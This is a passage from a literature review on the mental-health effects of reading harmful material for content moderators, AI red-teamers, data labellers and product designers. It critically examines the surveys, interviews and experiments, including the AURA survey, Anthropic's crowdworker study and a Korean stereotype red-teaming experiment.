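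The interviews took place in the Seattle area with 19 moderators and a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical-support workers, who did not expect to see distressing material. The groups were similar in age, education and pay. Five of the 19 moderators had probable PTSD according to the questionnaire, and the interviewers diagnosed it in one moderator.

That is 5.3% of the moderators, within the range of 0.2% to 8.4% that Gauthier and colleagues give for general populations. If questionnaires overcounted as much in the international group, only about nine of the 43 people with probable PTSD would have PTSD. A ratio based on five people is much too uncertain to rely on, but it is a good reason not to treat "probable PTSD" as PTSD.

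The comparison group is another reason for caution, because its members did not differ significantly from the moderators on the PTSD and depression questionnaires. Of the 26 people in the group, 8 had probable depression and 10 drank at hazardous levels, compared with 2 of the 19 moderators for hazardous drinking. A stressful technology job may cause some of these symptoms without any graphic content.

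Gauthier and colleagues report a very large difference in interviewer-rated PTSD severity, 1.5 standard deviations. Much of it seems to come from the scoring. The interviewers rated symptoms only in people whose experiences could count as trauma, and just one person in the comparison group qualified. That person scored 1 out of 80, and counting the other 25 as zero gives the group's average of 0.04.

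The evidence on mood is stronger. Three moderators had a current mood disorder and nobody in the other group did, although the difference was no longer significant three months later. Moderators were also more likely to have ever had major depression (11 of 19, against 7 of 26). Nobody assessed them before they took the job, so some of that depression may have begun earlier.

The number of hours moderators spent on distressing material each day did not predict symptoms in either group. This is weak evidence against a dose-response relation, because most moderators spent two to four hours a day on it, so hours varied little. The researchers suspect that employers were capping the hours.

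These results are hard to combine because the studies used different methods. Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, examined 143 studies that had tested psychological questionnaires in related jobs, and identified 12 measures that researchers could adapt for moderators. They found little agreement on what to measure, and few of the questionnaires had been properly tested in the regions where much of the moderation is done. The review covers measuring tools, so it doesn't give an overall rate of illness.

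### Coping styles

How people cope predicts symptoms more consistently than how much they see. *Content moderator coping strategies*, a second paper based on the open survey, reports that distress was not linked to drinking or smoking as such, but was linked to drinking more since taking the job. The 23 people who said they drank more averaged 17.9 on the CORE-10, compared with 11.7 for the other drinkers. Moderators who looked after themselves less well than before also had more symptoms, while those who talked to colleagues had fewer. Here too it is hard to tell cause from effect, and the paper acknowledges that poor mental health could be the cause of these habits.

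Spence and DeMarco gave moderators a standard questionnaire on coping. Moderators who tackled problems directly had less distress and secondary trauma, while those who relied on avoidance, such as denial or substance use, had more. The paper's results section is inconsistent about emotion-focused coping, which includes seeking comfort from others, linking it first with lower distress and then with higher.

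Gauthier and colleagues followed the Seattle participants for three months, and those who had relied more on avoidance at the start had more PTSD and depression symptoms at the end. This is better evidence of the order of events than a single survey provides, but the published analysis doesn't appear to adjust for symptoms at the start, so it may only show that people who were already unwell stayed unwell. The longest follow-up, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025), lasted 18 months, but it tracked moderators in a psychological support programme.

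### The Barcelona case

In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024) describe a 35-year-old woman who came to a psychiatric clinic in Barcelona in 2022. She had moderated content for five years, including images of sexual assault and child abuse, and had no previous psychiatric record. She had been having daily panic attacks for a year, along with vivid nightmares and intrusive images of what she had seen. She was terrified for her son's safety and avoided him. The symptoms interfered with her work. Psychological treatment and sertraline, an antidepressant, helped only partly.

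This case shows that a moderator with no psychiatric history can develop serious PTSD symptoms during the job. It also provides detail that surveys lack. Her fears matched the material, and her son seems to have become a reminder of it, much as Woodhams and Duran's model would predict. This match makes coincidence less likely, and Martinez-Sadurni and colleagues cautiously suggest that her symptoms were linked to the work in both timing and content.

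A case report can't show how often moderators become ill, because doctors write up patients who are ill and not the moderators who are fine. It also can't rule out that something else in the patient's life contributed. Not every ill moderator has PTSD. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a 2020 case report of a moderator whose intrusive thoughts, anxiety and insomnia fitted adjustment disorder better than PTSD.

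### Text, images and real victims

None of these surveys reports separate results for people who read text and people who watch videos. Spence and colleagues asked about anything distressing at work, whatever form it took. Gauthier and colleagues defined moderation as covering text, photos, audio and video, and reported the results together. About two-thirds of their international group had reviewed content involving child abuse, and a similar share had reviewed content involving terrorism. The Barcelona patient reviewed visual material. Much of the evidence therefore comes from people who see images of real victims, and there is no way to separate out the effect of those images.

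Of the material moderators see, hate speech is the closest to what a designer might read, since much of it is text and it doesn't have to involve a filmed victim. It was the most common kind of material at Spence and DeMarco's company, but they didn't compare moderators who saw only hate speech with those who also saw abuse. Gonzalez and Matias cite research linking work on hate speech with intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness, and say more research is needed on whether harm varies with the type of content.

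The pattern of exposure may be more relevant to designers than the rates of illness. A designer who sees something upsetting every week or so resembles the company's middle group, whose distress was almost the same as that of people who rarely saw upsetting material. This is mildly reassuring, although those moderators knew what their job involved and had a wellbeing service designed for them.

Gonzalez and Matias note that engineers and product designers also come across extreme material at work, but the surveys of moderators weren't designed to include them. Gauthier and colleagues required participants to have moderated for at least six hours a week for at least three months, so a designer who spent one afternoon a week reading harmful outputs would not have qualified.

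## Surveys and interviews with people who test and label AI systems

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a report on a Korean experiment, notes that there is still little psychological research on red-teamers. Most of the research consists of interviews with about two dozen people or fewer, which can show what bothers testers but not how common those problems are.

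### The AURA survey

The AURA study includes the closest thing to a survey of red-teamers' health. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, collected the data between June and August 2023, when few people red-teamed AI models for a living. They asked technology companies, and the vendors that supply those companies with content workers, to pass on the invitation. The questionnaire was anonymous and didn't ask who the respondent's employer was. Sixty-seven people completed it, and 22 gave hour-long interviews.

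Only nine of the 67 participants did any red-teaming, and only four did nothing else. The red-teamers worked with content for fewer hours a week and in shorter stretches, with a median of one and a half hours at a time, compared with three and a half for the whole sample.

The 67 respondents rated their sleep quality at an average of 3.46 on a five-point scale, between "fair" and "good". Their average rating for how often they had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts was 2.56 on a seven-point scale, and Zhang and colleagues describe these symptoms as rare.

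These averages don't suggest that most respondents were ill. But they mainly describe moderators and labellers, because 58 of the 67 people did no red-teaming. Nine red-teamers are also too few to rule out a fairly common problem. If one in five red-teamers had frequent nightmares, a random sample of nine would include none of them about 13% of the time (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13).

Zhang and colleagues report that people with more exposure slept worse, but the published figures are inconsistent. Sleep quality correlates positively with weekly hours (0.36) and with hours at a stretch (0.43), which would mean that people with more exposure slept better if a high score means good sleep. The same paragraph gives a negative correlation (−0.27) between nightmares and sleep quality, which makes sense only if a high score does mean good sleep. The most likely explanation is that the two correlations with hours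 are missing their minus signs. Even then, hours at a stretch would account for only about 18% of the variation in sleep (0.43²), and long shifts can disrupt sleep whatever the worker is looking at.

The survey had no comparison group and included only people still doing the work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who had left might have answered differently. Surveys of current moderators have the same weakness.

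### What content workers described

The interviews and written comments are much grimmer than the averages. One respondent described the job as scarring their brain for money. Another could no longer watch or listen to stories involving crimes against children or severe violence. Two had intrusive thoughts and guilt, and kept going over past decisions outside work. One interviewee felt both hardened and hypersensitive.

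Seven of the 22 interviewees did some red-teaming. One interviewee described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, then taking that language back to the team. The study claims that the better red-teamers were at the work, the worse they could feel about themselves for making the model produce harmful output. Pendse and colleagues' idea of interactional labour would predict this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people felt this way. In their later workshops, moral injury was among the problems that participants were least inclined to recognise, though only one of the 14 participants was an AI tester.

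Some red-teamers ran prompts from a ready-made list instead of inventing their own, and one found it reassuring to be able to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". The outputs could be just as nasty, so the relief must have come from not having written the request. This is only one person's remark, but it is better evidence than the survey that authorship matters, because the survey can't separate the effect of eliciting harmful material from the effect of reading it.

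All the survey respondents said they had access to professional support, such as therapy. Five of the nine red-teamers had used it, as had 43 of the other 58 people. With so few red-teamers, this difference could easily be due to chance. The interviews suggest several reasons for not using support. One person didn't feel affected enough, and another said wellbeing sessions weren't for vendors' staff. A third, who red-teamed only occasionally, was satisfied with taking walks or playing Tetris after a disturbing image.

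### Anthropic's crowdworkers

A year earlier, the AI company Anthropic had reported a much happier experience among its testers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to make chatbots say offensive or harmful things in text conversations, and the workers made 38,961 attempts. The chatbots are long obsolete, but few other red-teaming projects have published any measure of how participants felt.

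The project had two tasks. In the main task, an "attacker" chose a topic and tried to get the chatbot to misbehave, usually over one to four exchanges. In the review task, a smaller group read 1,000 of the finished conversations, rated how well each attack had worked and labelled its subject. Three reviewers read each conversation.

Ganguli and colleagues thought reviewing could be riskier, because reviewers read harmful conversations they had no part in writing. Pendse and colleagues worry more about the person who elicits the material. The disagreement matters for designers, who write their own prompts but don't ask for the harmful replies.

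Anthropic's staff interviewed people who had managed content moderation at large technology companies and designed the project around their advice. Attackers and reviewers both received specific warnings about what they might see. Attackers could avoid any subject they found upsetting, and the instructions suggested breaks, walks and limits on time spent. Reviewers saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour, had no quota, and shared a chat channel with one another and the research staff.

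Reviewers also received an optional wellbeing survey, which asked how much the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Fifteen people returned a total of 49 forms. The average for "upset" was 0.31. "Ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid" each averaged 0.24, and "hostile" averaged 0.16. Positive feelings averaged higher but were still modest, from 0.92 for "inspired" to 1.73 for "attentive". In the comments, reviewers called the tasks fun and asked for more.

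These scores are low, but a low average is possible even with a few bad days. A mean of 0.31 over 49 forms comes to a total of about 15 points, which could be 15 forms with the mildest degree of upset, or three with the maximum, one with a 3 and 45 with none. Since the same people could fill in several forms, the upset might also have been concentrated in one or two reviewers. The survey asked only about feelings caused by the tasks they had just completed, so it wasn't designed to detect later effects, such as a nightmare the following week.

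The published ratings cover only the reviewers. Citing surveys and informal feedback, Ganguli and colleagues say that the attackers also enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions, but they give no figures. The best-known evidence that red-teaming can be pleasant therefore comes mostly from people who read conversations rather than attacked a model.

### Why the two studies sound so different

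The two studies differ less in their numbers than in their quotations. Nightmares were rare in one, and negative feelings were weak in the other. The AURA study sounds darker mainly because people described at length, in interviews and answers to open questions, how the work had affected them. A few badly affected people can provide most of the memorable quotations without changing an average much.

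The jobs also differed in ways that would make one more upsetting than the other.

| | AURA | Anthropic's attackers | Anthropic's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67 surveyed, including 9 red-teamers | 324 | 15 answered the wellbeing survey |
| Material | Text, images, audio and video | Text | Text |
| Choice | Varied between teams | Chose their own topics | Could skip after a preview |
| Amount of work | Red-teamers: median of 15 hours a week | Sets of five short conversations | Sets of ten conversations |
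| Pay | Mostly full-time jobs | Mostly per set | By the hour |
| Published measure | Sleep, nightmares and intrusive thoughts | None | Ten emotions |

The most important difference may be that the crowdworkers could choose their topics. A crowdworker with a history of self-harm could avoid that subject and spend the whole project trying to get the chatbot to recommend shoplifting, but a red-teamer whose job is to test for child abuse material has to look for it. Several AURA interviewees had handled such material or terrorist content. In Anthropic's conversations, discrimination and offensive language were the most common subjects, while child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common. The crowdworkers judged only about 35% of their attempts successful, so many conversations probably contained nothing very bad.

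Whether offensive language hurts may depend on whom it targets. Of the 115 attackers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white and 94 were heterosexual. Racist and homophobic outputs would not usually have insulted them personally, although sexist outputs could have, since just over half were women. One AURA interviewee wanted people of all backgrounds on the testing team but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group could have a long-term effect.

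Hourly pay can explain the reviewers' good mood but not the attackers'. Anthropic recruited 307 of the 324 attackers through the website Mechanical Turk and paid them between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. This rewarded speed, and some workers saved effort by using a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another. Filling in a template is tedious, but it is probably less upsetting than spending an afternoon thinking like a white supremacist.

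About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. A crowdworker who disliked the task could do one set and never return, whereas an employee has to resign or ask for a transfer. The AURA study also missed people who had left, but crowdworkers can leave so easily that the prolific ones were probably those who minded the task least.

Respondents may also have adjusted their answers to suit whoever was asking. Anthropic's staff sent the wellbeing survey through the chat channel they used to assign paid work. One reviewer's comment, "Happy to do more of these", is feedback, but a freelancer might also say it to please a good client. Zhang and colleagues didn't know where their respondents worked, which made complaints safer. They also asked what was difficult about the job and how it could be better supported, which encouraged respondents to mention problems.

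All these conditions changed together, so the comparison can't show which one protected Anthropic's workers, or whether they needed much protection. It does show that, under good conditions, paid work reading harmful text need not be miserable.

### First-hand accounts from red-teamers

Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, have written about red-teaming from their own experience. WBUR (2024), a Boston public radio station, interviewed them after their article "Getting AI ready for the real world takes a terrible human toll" appeared in *The Boston Globe* in January 2024. They described a dead face swinging by its hair from a hand, and expected to remember it "for way too long". They also wrote that the work will never be finished, a complaint that Pendse and colleagues share.

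The account shows that a single AI output can leave a vivid memory in educated professionals who have other careers and know that the scene is invented. In that respect, they are more like designers than outsourced moderators are. But they were hired to push a model towards extreme material, and people who found the work dull would have had less reason to write about it.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. The interviewees included employees, contractors, university researchers and a product manager, and more than half had under a year's experience. The interviewers asked how harmful outputs affected participants and what their employers did about it. Most companies offered no formal psychological support. One contractor said staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health, and another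 interviewee felt they were adding to their colleagues' suffering.

Most of the interviewees worked mainly with text, but they described the strain as worst for images and video, especially when they had to label graphic or pornographic material. Woodhams and Duran likewise expect pictures and sound to be riskier than text. This is mildly reassuring for a designer of a text chatbot, though the interviewees gave impressions and nobody measured their symptoms.

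One woman told Ren and colleagues that her company had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. A male colleague had resigned after saying that the material affected his sex life, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. If other companies do the same, a survey of current staff could make the work look safer than it is, because managers would be replacing people who complain with people they expect to tolerate the work. But this detailed account comes from one of only two women among the 17 interviewees.

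### Fatigue from conflict at work

People who work on AI can also become exhausted without reading anything gruesome. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation (Malone-Gawu, 2025), draws on interviews with AI practitioners in North America, including data scientists, company founders and consultants, about bias in the systems they build, manage or advise on. The dissertation reports nine interviewees, though one of its tables lists ten.

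Several participants described what Malone-Gawu calls emotional and moral fatigue. They repeatedly raised concerns about fairness to colleagues who kept putting deadlines and performance targets first. One said, "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy." Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain, because colleagues expected them to speak for everyone the product might harm.

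The dissertation did not set out to study this fatigue, and Malone-Gawu doesn't report how many interviewees had it or how badly. The interviews are still useful here because they describe distress caused by losing arguments about fairness, which a filter that hid every offensive output would not relieve. Selinger and Leong's case is different, because they would still remember the dead face even if managers acted on every concern.

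Warnings and shorter sessions might help someone upset by the content, but someone worn out by being ignored needs the authority to delay a launch, or at least a manager who takes the problem seriously.

Both causes can be present in the same job. A contractor told Ren and colleagues that, on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defending side win to avoid trouble later. Anyone could find that demoralising, even if the outputs were harmless. In the AURA interviews, one red-teamer said that the team was always overbooked because it had so many features to review, and another was nervous about keeping up with a growing volume of material. When testers say that their work is draining, managers and schedules are part of the reason.

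For some people, the distress caused by an output may be hard to separate from the distress caused by colleagues' response to it. A designer might read a reply that demeans her own ethnic group, report it, and hear that the fix will have to wait until after the launch. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies treated ethics work as a low-status chore and often gave it to women and other underrepresented staff. The people most exposed to insulting outputs may therefore also be the ones who have to argue about them.

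### What is known about designers

There appears to be no published study that asks product designers or user-experience researchers how upsetting outputs affect them. The closest evidence comes from the interviews by Wang and colleagues, which didn't cover health.

In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 "task designers" about how they warn crowdworkers of upsetting content. Task designers write and post jobs for crowdworkers, such as labelling violent text or attacking a model. Many designers relied on their own assumptions about what counts as harmful, and often inferred only afterwards, from indirect signs, that a task had upset people. Some feared that warnings would make the data worse. The research questions concerned the crowdworkers' wellbeing, not the designers'.

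Their reliance on personal judgement suggests a risk for product teams. A lead designer who has read hundreds of upsetting replies may no longer notice what would shock a new colleague, and so may not think to warn them. Similarly, one AURA interviewee said that becoming hardened to harmful content in moderation work could cloud a person's judgement.

*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) reports on focus groups with 30 American technology workers, five or six of them designers or user-experience researchers. They discussed the hazards of AI that seems human, not the effects of reading harmful outputs. *The role of large language models in UI/UX design* (2025) reviews 38 studies of how designers use language models. The main difficulties it lists are made-up facts, unstable results from prompts and limited explanations of what the model did. Distress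 isn't on the list, but this doesn't show that designers don't experience it, because researchers who study productivity have little reason to ask about it.

Anthropic's reviewers are probably the people in these studies most like a designer checking a chatbot's replies. They read text to look for faults and did not have to elicit the material themselves. Their low scores make it seem unlikely that a typical designer finds this reading very distressing. But the reviewers knew that harmful conversations were coming and could skip any of them, whereas a designer fixing a prompt gets no warning and has to read the bad reply closely to work out what went wrong.

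Some designers may also have had much heavier exposure in an earlier job. Many of the content workers Zhang and colleagues studied saw their work as an entry-level position that could lead to fields such as user-experience design. A survey of designers would need to ask about past jobs, or researchers might wrongly attribute memories from moderating videos to a chatbot.

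## Experiments that measure distress from the task itself

An experiment can isolate the effect of the outputs better than a survey can, by measuring people just before and after the task or by giving different groups different material. Such experiments with AI outputs are very rare. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) called for research on how stereotypes in chatbots' replies affect the people they describe, and only one experiment since then appears to have measured their distress directly. In that Korean experiment, reported in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim and colleagues asked 20 people to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots to demean the participants' own group.

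### The Korean experiment

The participants were students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans have a disparaging word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and many people treat a degree from one as a sign of lower ability, in hiring and even in dating.

Kim and colleagues recruited through two online forums, with a notice warning that the material might be offensive, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants described times when the stereotype had upset them and filled in a questionnaire on trauma symptoms. The researchers turned away seven who reported signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, and gave them details of counselling services. Of the 20 people chosen, 18 said the stereotype caused them at least some discomfort.

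After a 20-minute briefing, each participant attacked a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, an average of 2.6 successes per person. Any effect on them therefore followed only a few harmful conversations, whereas the designer in the earlier illustration would read 24 harmful outputs in a day.

Participants answered the same questionnaires before and after the task. They rated their distress from 0 to 100 and the strength of 20 positive and negative emotions. They also answered questions about self-esteem, collective self-esteem (how they value their group and their place in it) and stigma consciousness (how strongly they expect others to judge them by a stereotype about their group).

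| Measure | Change | t | Effect size (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 4.81 | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 4.45 | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness | Rose | 3.17 | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 2.10 | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | 1.21 | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No clear change | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.708 |

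### What an effect size of 1.08 means here

Each person served as their own comparison, so d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The t statistic is the same average change divided by its standard error, which is that standard deviation over the square root of the number of people. This gives a simple relation, which *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* also sets out:

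d = t / √n

For distress, the effect size is 4.81 / √20 = 4.81 / 4.47 = 1.08. The same formula gives the other effect sizes in the table.

Lakens (2013) argues in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that a measure of this kind is the best summary of change within a person, which is the question here. But it reflects how consistent the change was as well as how big. If distress rose by an average of 5.4 points and the changes had a standard deviation of 5, d would be 1.08. It would also be 1.08 if the average rise was 27 points and the standard deviation 25, even though most people would hardly notice the first rise and would be upset for hours by the second.

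The figure does show that most participants felt worse. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of people, or 17 out of 20, would become more distressed. The result isn't directly comparable with the 0.65 for moderators with daily exposure, because the 0.65 comes from comparing different people with one another. The result is also imprecise, since with 20 participants the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.6.

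### Which results survive correction

The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. Kim and colleagues tested the six outcomes in the table and four subscales of collective self-esteem. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083 for six tests and 0.005 for ten. The p-values for distress and negative emotions are well below both thresholds. Stigma consciousness is significant with six tests and right at the threshold with ten. It is significant in both cases under the Holm correction, which relaxes the threshold a little after each significant result. Collective self-esteem (p = 0.049) is not significant under either correction.

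Scores on two subscales of collective self-esteem also fell, but neither drop was significant after correction. These subscales measure how worthy a member of their group participants feel (uncorrected p = 0.013) and how well they think outsiders regard the group (uncorrected p = 0.040). Participants' own opinion of their group didn't change significantly even before correction. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people came to expect more prejudice, but weak evidence that they thought less of their own group.

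The result for individual self-esteem also does not establish that it held steady, because the interval runs from a slight rise to a medium-sized fall (about −0.2 to 0.7). Kim and colleagues nevertheless suggest that participants may have protected themselves by seeing their pain as a contribution to others.

### Hurt, and wanting more time

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of disputing them. Others felt tense and hurt, worried about their future, or drained and ashamed.

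Yet 14 participants said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Four thought it was about right, and one asked to finish ten minutes early. Most looked back on the session favourably and were willing to take part again. Many felt they were helping to protect people like themselves, and that they now understood how readily a chatbot goes along with a user's prejudice.

These reactions can occur together. One of the five participants who worried the researchers was hurt by the replies but still proud of having completed an attack. Some pride was likely, since the briefing had presented red-teaming as a way to make AI safer and each insult counted as a success. Some participants also welcomed a rare chance to talk about a prejudice that is awkward to discuss in Korea. People can find work worthwhile even when it harms them, so their enthusiasm is a poor test of whether the work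 is safe.

The interviews also suggest that the replies hurt because several participants took them as what society secretly thinks. One said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". This somewhat supports the earlier conjecture that an insult from a model can carry more authority than one from a stranger.

Other participants found it painful to ask the chatbot for harmful outputs. One felt ashamed of trying to make ChatGPT agree that people from regional universities were inferior, even though none of their attacks succeeded. Another felt relieved when the chatbot refused. Pendse and colleagues' idea of interactional labour would predict this shame.

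### What the design leaves unknown

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, so the rise in distress can't be attributed to the outputs alone. Participants found the task hard, rating their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found it more frustrating also had larger increases in negative emotions (a correlation of 0.54). Researchers also watched them over a video call. To write convincing prompts, participants drew on their own memories of discrimination, which could be upsetting even without a chatbot. They also knew what the study was about and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

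Three comparison groups would separate most of these causes. People from prestigious universities could write prompts to elicit the same stereotype, which would show how much the distress depends on being its target. Some regional graduates could read finished conversations without writing prompts, and others could work on an equally difficult but harmless task. The reading group would be the most useful for designers, because nobody has measured distress in people who read such replies about themselves without asking for them.

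The selection of participants could bias the result in either direction. The seven applicants with signs of hyperarousal might have reacted more strongly than anyone who took part. An employer who doesn't screen its staff would have some people like them. But the researchers also looked for people whom the stereotype had already hurt, and a random sample of regional graduates might have cared less.

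It is also unclear how long the distress lasted, because participants filled in the second set of questionnaires straight after the task, before most of the aftercare. They then rested for at least five minutes with a guided breathing video, followed by an interview and a debriefing that described discomfort as a normal response. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress throughout and could end the session, and anyone who stopped early still received full pay. Free counselling was available for a week.

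The questionnaires therefore probably measured distress near its peak, and can't show whether the breathing exercise or the debriefing reduced it. Nobody reported lasting distress, but someone who felt ashamed might not have said so. *Experimental trauma rapidly modifies functional connectivity* notes that the symptoms volunteers develop after a trauma film last for hours or days and decline within a week. Short questionnaires the next morning and a week later would have shown whether distress faded as quickly here.

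Kim and colleagues warn that repeated sessions could have far more serious consequences. They could, but people might also get used to the material, and a single session can't show which would happen.

### Shocks to a virtual victim

The best evidence that people can be distressed by hurting something they know isn't real comes from the virtual-reality experiment that Pendse and colleagues cite. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Slater, Antley and colleagues asked 34 people to test the memory of a computer-generated woman. Participants were supposed to turn up the voltage and press a button to "shock" her after each of her 20 wrong or missing answers.

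Twenty-three participants could see and hear the woman. She showed growing discomfort, said that she had never agreed to this and demanded to stop. The other 11 saw her for a few seconds at the start and then received her answers only as text.

| | Saw and heard her | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 of 23 | 11 of 11 |
| Wanted to stop at some point | 12 of 23 | 1 of 11 |
| Average heart rate at rest | 70 | 78 |
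| At the start of the task | 74 | 82 |
| At the end of the task | 78 | 79 |
| Typical wait before the next-to-last shock | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

The most striking result is the long wait after the woman stopped answering, since the rules said to treat silence as a mistake. Eight of the people who could see her read the question out again, which would make little sense if they were treating her as only a picture. Nobody in the text group did this.

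Slater and colleagues' results give only limited support to Pendse and colleagues' claim that even the text-only participants showed significant stress responses. Heart rates in the text group rose when the task began but were almost back to the resting level by the end, and these participants didn't report a significant increase in bodily symptoms such as trembling or sweating. Their skin conductance did change around the shocks, but each shock came with a loud buzz. Starting an unfamiliar test could explain much of the rest of their response.

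More importantly, the woman never protested in the text version. The two versions therefore differed both in how participants met her and in whether she objected, and Slater and colleagues say they don't know what effect written protests would have had. Written protests would have been the closest match to red-teaming, where a tester who plays an abuser may well read a chatbot's pleas for the abuse to stop. The experiment can't show how upsetting those pleas would be. It is more relevant to people who test AI products with a voice and a face.

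### Reading hateful text without asking for it

There is more research on people who read or watch hateful material, though most of it predates chatbots. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies published up to 2021. Its most alarming result is a large increase in depressive symptoms after exposure (effect size 1.11, 95% interval 0.80 to 1.42).

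That figure comes from only two studies, with 187 participants in total. One showed Black Americans hateful material about Black people on social media. The other was a thesis on heterosexual and gay men that didn't assign participants to groups at random. Clinical depression lasts at least two weeks, so a questionnaire given after a brief exposure can detect low mood but not the illness. The link was much weaker, at 0.27, in five surveys that compared people's ordinary exposure with their symptoms.

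Two other experiments measured aversion to the content itself and found almost no average effect (0.03), but the interval, from −1.22 to 1.28, is too wide to rule out much. It would be odd if hateful posts depressed people without bothering them, so the near-zero average probably reflects the small number of studies more than how people react.

In one experiment in the review, exposure to hate in traditional media made almost no difference to the collective self-esteem of 122 American Muslims (−0.01, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.34). Unlike the Korean experiment, this one had a comparison group. The result adds to the doubt about whether a short exposure changes how people value their own group, although seeing hate in the media is different from prompting a chatbot to produce it.

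*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment most like an output reviewer's job. In it, 2,622 adults in Germany and the United States acted as moderators, each judging eight invented posts that ranged from mild generalisations to calls for killing. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer questions about free speech either before or after judging the posts. They didn't measure distress, but they found that those who answered afterwards were less tolerant of extreme opinions.

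Munzert and colleagues' method would suit a study of designers. A random half of a product team could rate their distress before an afternoon of reading outputs, and the other half could rate theirs afterwards. The first half would serve as a control group, and nobody would have to miss work or read anything extra.

Measuring distress may also miss some of the harm. In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, volunteers in a brain scanner read either hateful comments about Arab and Muslim immigrants or comments on topics such as politics and the economy. Both sets ranged from mildly negative to offensive, so the comparison wasn't simply between nasty and pleasant text. The hateful comments weakened brain mechanisms involved in understanding other people's pain. If that also happens to reviewers, some of them may become less sensitive without feeling upset, and a distress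 scale wouldn't detect the change. But a change in brain activity doesn't show that anyone treats people worse, and the volunteers weren't reading as part of a job.

### Who notices the harm

People may judge an output more harshly when it targets their own group. The main evidence comes from *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project in which 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules. Other participants read the conversations and rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule in question. When an attack targeted a race or gender, the researchers usually chose raters from that group but also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison.

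For hate speech, members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combined figures are less reliable. Weidinger and colleagues report 45% for members, but give both 30% and 39% for outsiders. Neither outsider figure is consistent with 41% on each rule, because a combined rate must lie between the separate rates.

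Only 17% of the conversations in this research had raters from both inside and outside the targeted group. The two groups were mostly judging different conversations, so some of the gap in their ratings could come from what they happened to read. Kim and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as showing that members of a targeted group rate the same conversation as more harmful.

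The written reasons that raters gave are more informative than the percentages. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while raters outside the group seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass. A designer from the targeted group may therefore notice insults that colleagues miss, and so encounter more of them in the same outputs. The study doesn't show whether noticing them is also more painful. Weidinger and colleagues gave raters rest breaks and a way to opt out, but the ratings measured whether the chatbot broke rules, not how the raters felt.

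## Journalism, court cases and workers' own reports

Experiments last an hour or two and surveys mostly collect numbers, so neither shows much of what months of this work are like. Most information about that comes from reporters, lawyers and the workers themselves. Their claims need to be checked separately, because a payslip is good evidence of what someone earned, but a lawsuit gives only one side's account of what made them ill.

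### The Kenyan workers who read text for OpenAI

The case that Perrigo investigated for TIME magazine is the most relevant to people who read chatbot replies, because the material was text. OpenAI needed examples labelled by people to train a filter for toxic language, so from November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. Much of the text seemed to come from the worst parts of the internet, and some of it described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

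About three dozen people did the labelling, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three of them said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Even 70 of the shortest passages would add up to about 7,000 words a day. At 250 passages, a worker would have had about two minutes for each. By comparison, the designer in the earlier illustration met 24 harmful outputs in a day, scattered among hundreds of harmless ones.

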